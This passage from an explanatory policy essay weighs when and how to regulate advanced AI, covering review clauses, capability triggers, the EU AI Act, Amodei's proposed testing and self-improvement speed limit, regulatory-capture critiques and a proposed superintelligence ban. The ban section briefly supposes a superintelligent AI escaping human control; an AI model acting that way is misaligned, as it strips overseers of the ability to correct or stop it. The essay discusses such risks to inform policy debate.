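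In the numerical illustration, a review that halved the harm from wrong rules would raise the value of acting now from 0.10 to 0.20, compared with 0.16 for waiting. But if powerful companies also used the review to weaken good rules, and right rules lost a third of their value, the value of acting now would fall back to 0.10. Whether the law lapses or stays in force when legislators cannot agree therefore matters a great deal, because its opponents only have to block renewal if it lapses, but need a majority to amend it if it stays in force.

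Another option is a trigger, a rule that takes effect only when AI reaches a certain capability. People can agree to it before they know who will lose by it, and it imposes little burden if the capability never arrives. OpenAI's leaders proposed something similar in November 2026. VandeHei and Allen (2026) reported in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* that the leaders want shared limits on how far AI may exceed human intelligence, and that companies would have to prove their safeguards work before passing each limit.

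A trigger works only if someone trustworthy can tell when AI has reached it. AI companies know the most about their own models, but they also have the strongest reason to dispute a finding that a model has reached the trigger. Triggers are also subject to policy drift. If a law applies to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and developers learn to build equally dangerous models with less, the law will cover fewer of them even though its text hasn't changed.

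Governments can also build a general capacity to respond. Nagar and Eaves recommend that they learn what the most advanced models can do, collect data on how people use them, and plan for several possible futures. Britain has placed part of its AI Security Institute in Silicon Valley, and France experiments with AI in its own public-sector laboratory. This approach is the least vulnerable to the Collingridge dilemma, because good data and skilled staff are useful whatever AI turns out to do. But expertise alone does not restrain anyone, and a government could also use it to watch its own citizens, so courts and legislators need to be able to limit this capacity.

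These approaches work better together. A capability trigger needs evaluators who can measure the capability, and a review by people who know little about the technology will probably repeat the original mistakes. Evaluators should therefore come first, before companies can refuse to cooperate with them.

### The laws and proposals of 2026

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, is the clearest case of early action. Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3 percent of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher (The Next Web, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...*, 2026). The Commission therefore had these powers before the most capable models existed. It can use them without a new majority, but it must be willing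 to confront very large companies.

The Act also imposes duties on high-risk systems, such as those that companies use in hiring. Acemoglu and Lensman see their results as support for treating uses differently according to risk. But a 2026 amendment postponed these duties from August 2026 to December 2027 for some systems, and to August 2028 for others (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). If METR's 3.6-month doubling time holds, the software tasks AI can complete will become about 22 times longer during the first group's 16-month delay. The delay may lead to better technical standards, but it also gives companies more time to build businesses around systems that do not meet them.

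Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026) proposed five principles for US legislation on the most advanced models. Companies would have to assess risks when they start training a model or using it internally. Government agencies or licensed outside organizations would test the model, and the government could block its release or even its training. Independent evaluators would work inside the companies with roughly the access of an employee. A speed limit would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, and another rule would moderate the pace of progress across the industry.

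The speed limit could be a wait of 60 to 90 days before a new model helps develop the next one. Stanton (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait. Neither period is long enough for a legislature to react, but 60 to 90 days could give evaluators time to find a serious problem and regulators time to stop the model's use.

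Amodei's principles depend partly on governments acting before power shifts. A government could introduce testing and reporting requirements later, as it has for many established industries. The power to block training would be harder to introduce later, because a company with a decisive lead would have more to lose by obeying and more means of resisting. Amodei argues that the rules must be mandatory because a single company that doesn't follow them could put the public at risk.

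Critics suspect that the leading companies want rules that protect their position. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies control the rules meant to constrain them. Political Wire's *AI Giants Beg for New Regulations* (2026) suggests that the companies may want to block new competitors. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) supports regulation but points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow. Noah's *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way* (2026) also supports regulation, but not rules that Anthropic and OpenAI have written.

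The objection is stronger against some provisions than others. If testing a model costs $10 million, a company spending $1 billion on the model will hardly notice, but one spending $20 million may give up. Lawmakers can reduce this problem by exempting smaller models, as Amodei's earlier proposal did with a threshold for computing power. A speed limit is harder to fix, because the leader may find it easier to stay ahead if it has to wait no longer than its rivals.

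The companies may also be sincere. Each might prefer to go slower if its rivals did the same, and *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reported that the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace in September. Their support makes a law more likely to pass and to last, but the theory gives no reason to think it makes the law better. A law is better judged by whether it gives power to people outside the industry. One that relies on independently funded evaluators would pass this test more easily than one that relies on evaluators whose income depends on the companies they inspect.

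The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, sponsored by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, depends most on taking effect before superintelligence exists. If a superintelligent AI could escape human control or make its owner unchallengeable, a ban that came afterward would be useless. The bill would therefore outlaw both superintelligent AI and systems with traits its sponsors regard as precursors. But it also carries the greatest risk of a harmful design mistake. Reason objected in *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) that it would cover existing systems. In November, Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

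It is uncertain whether any US law will pass. Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027, and a spokesperson for their Senate leader has said that AI will be a top priority. Steven Cohen, a professor of public affairs at Columbia University, told Stanton that he expects the Trump administration to veto anything Congress passes. Overriding a veto would require at least 67 votes in the Senate if every senator voted. Shobita Parthasarathy, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, thinks some Republicans may now be willing to cooperate on AI safety.
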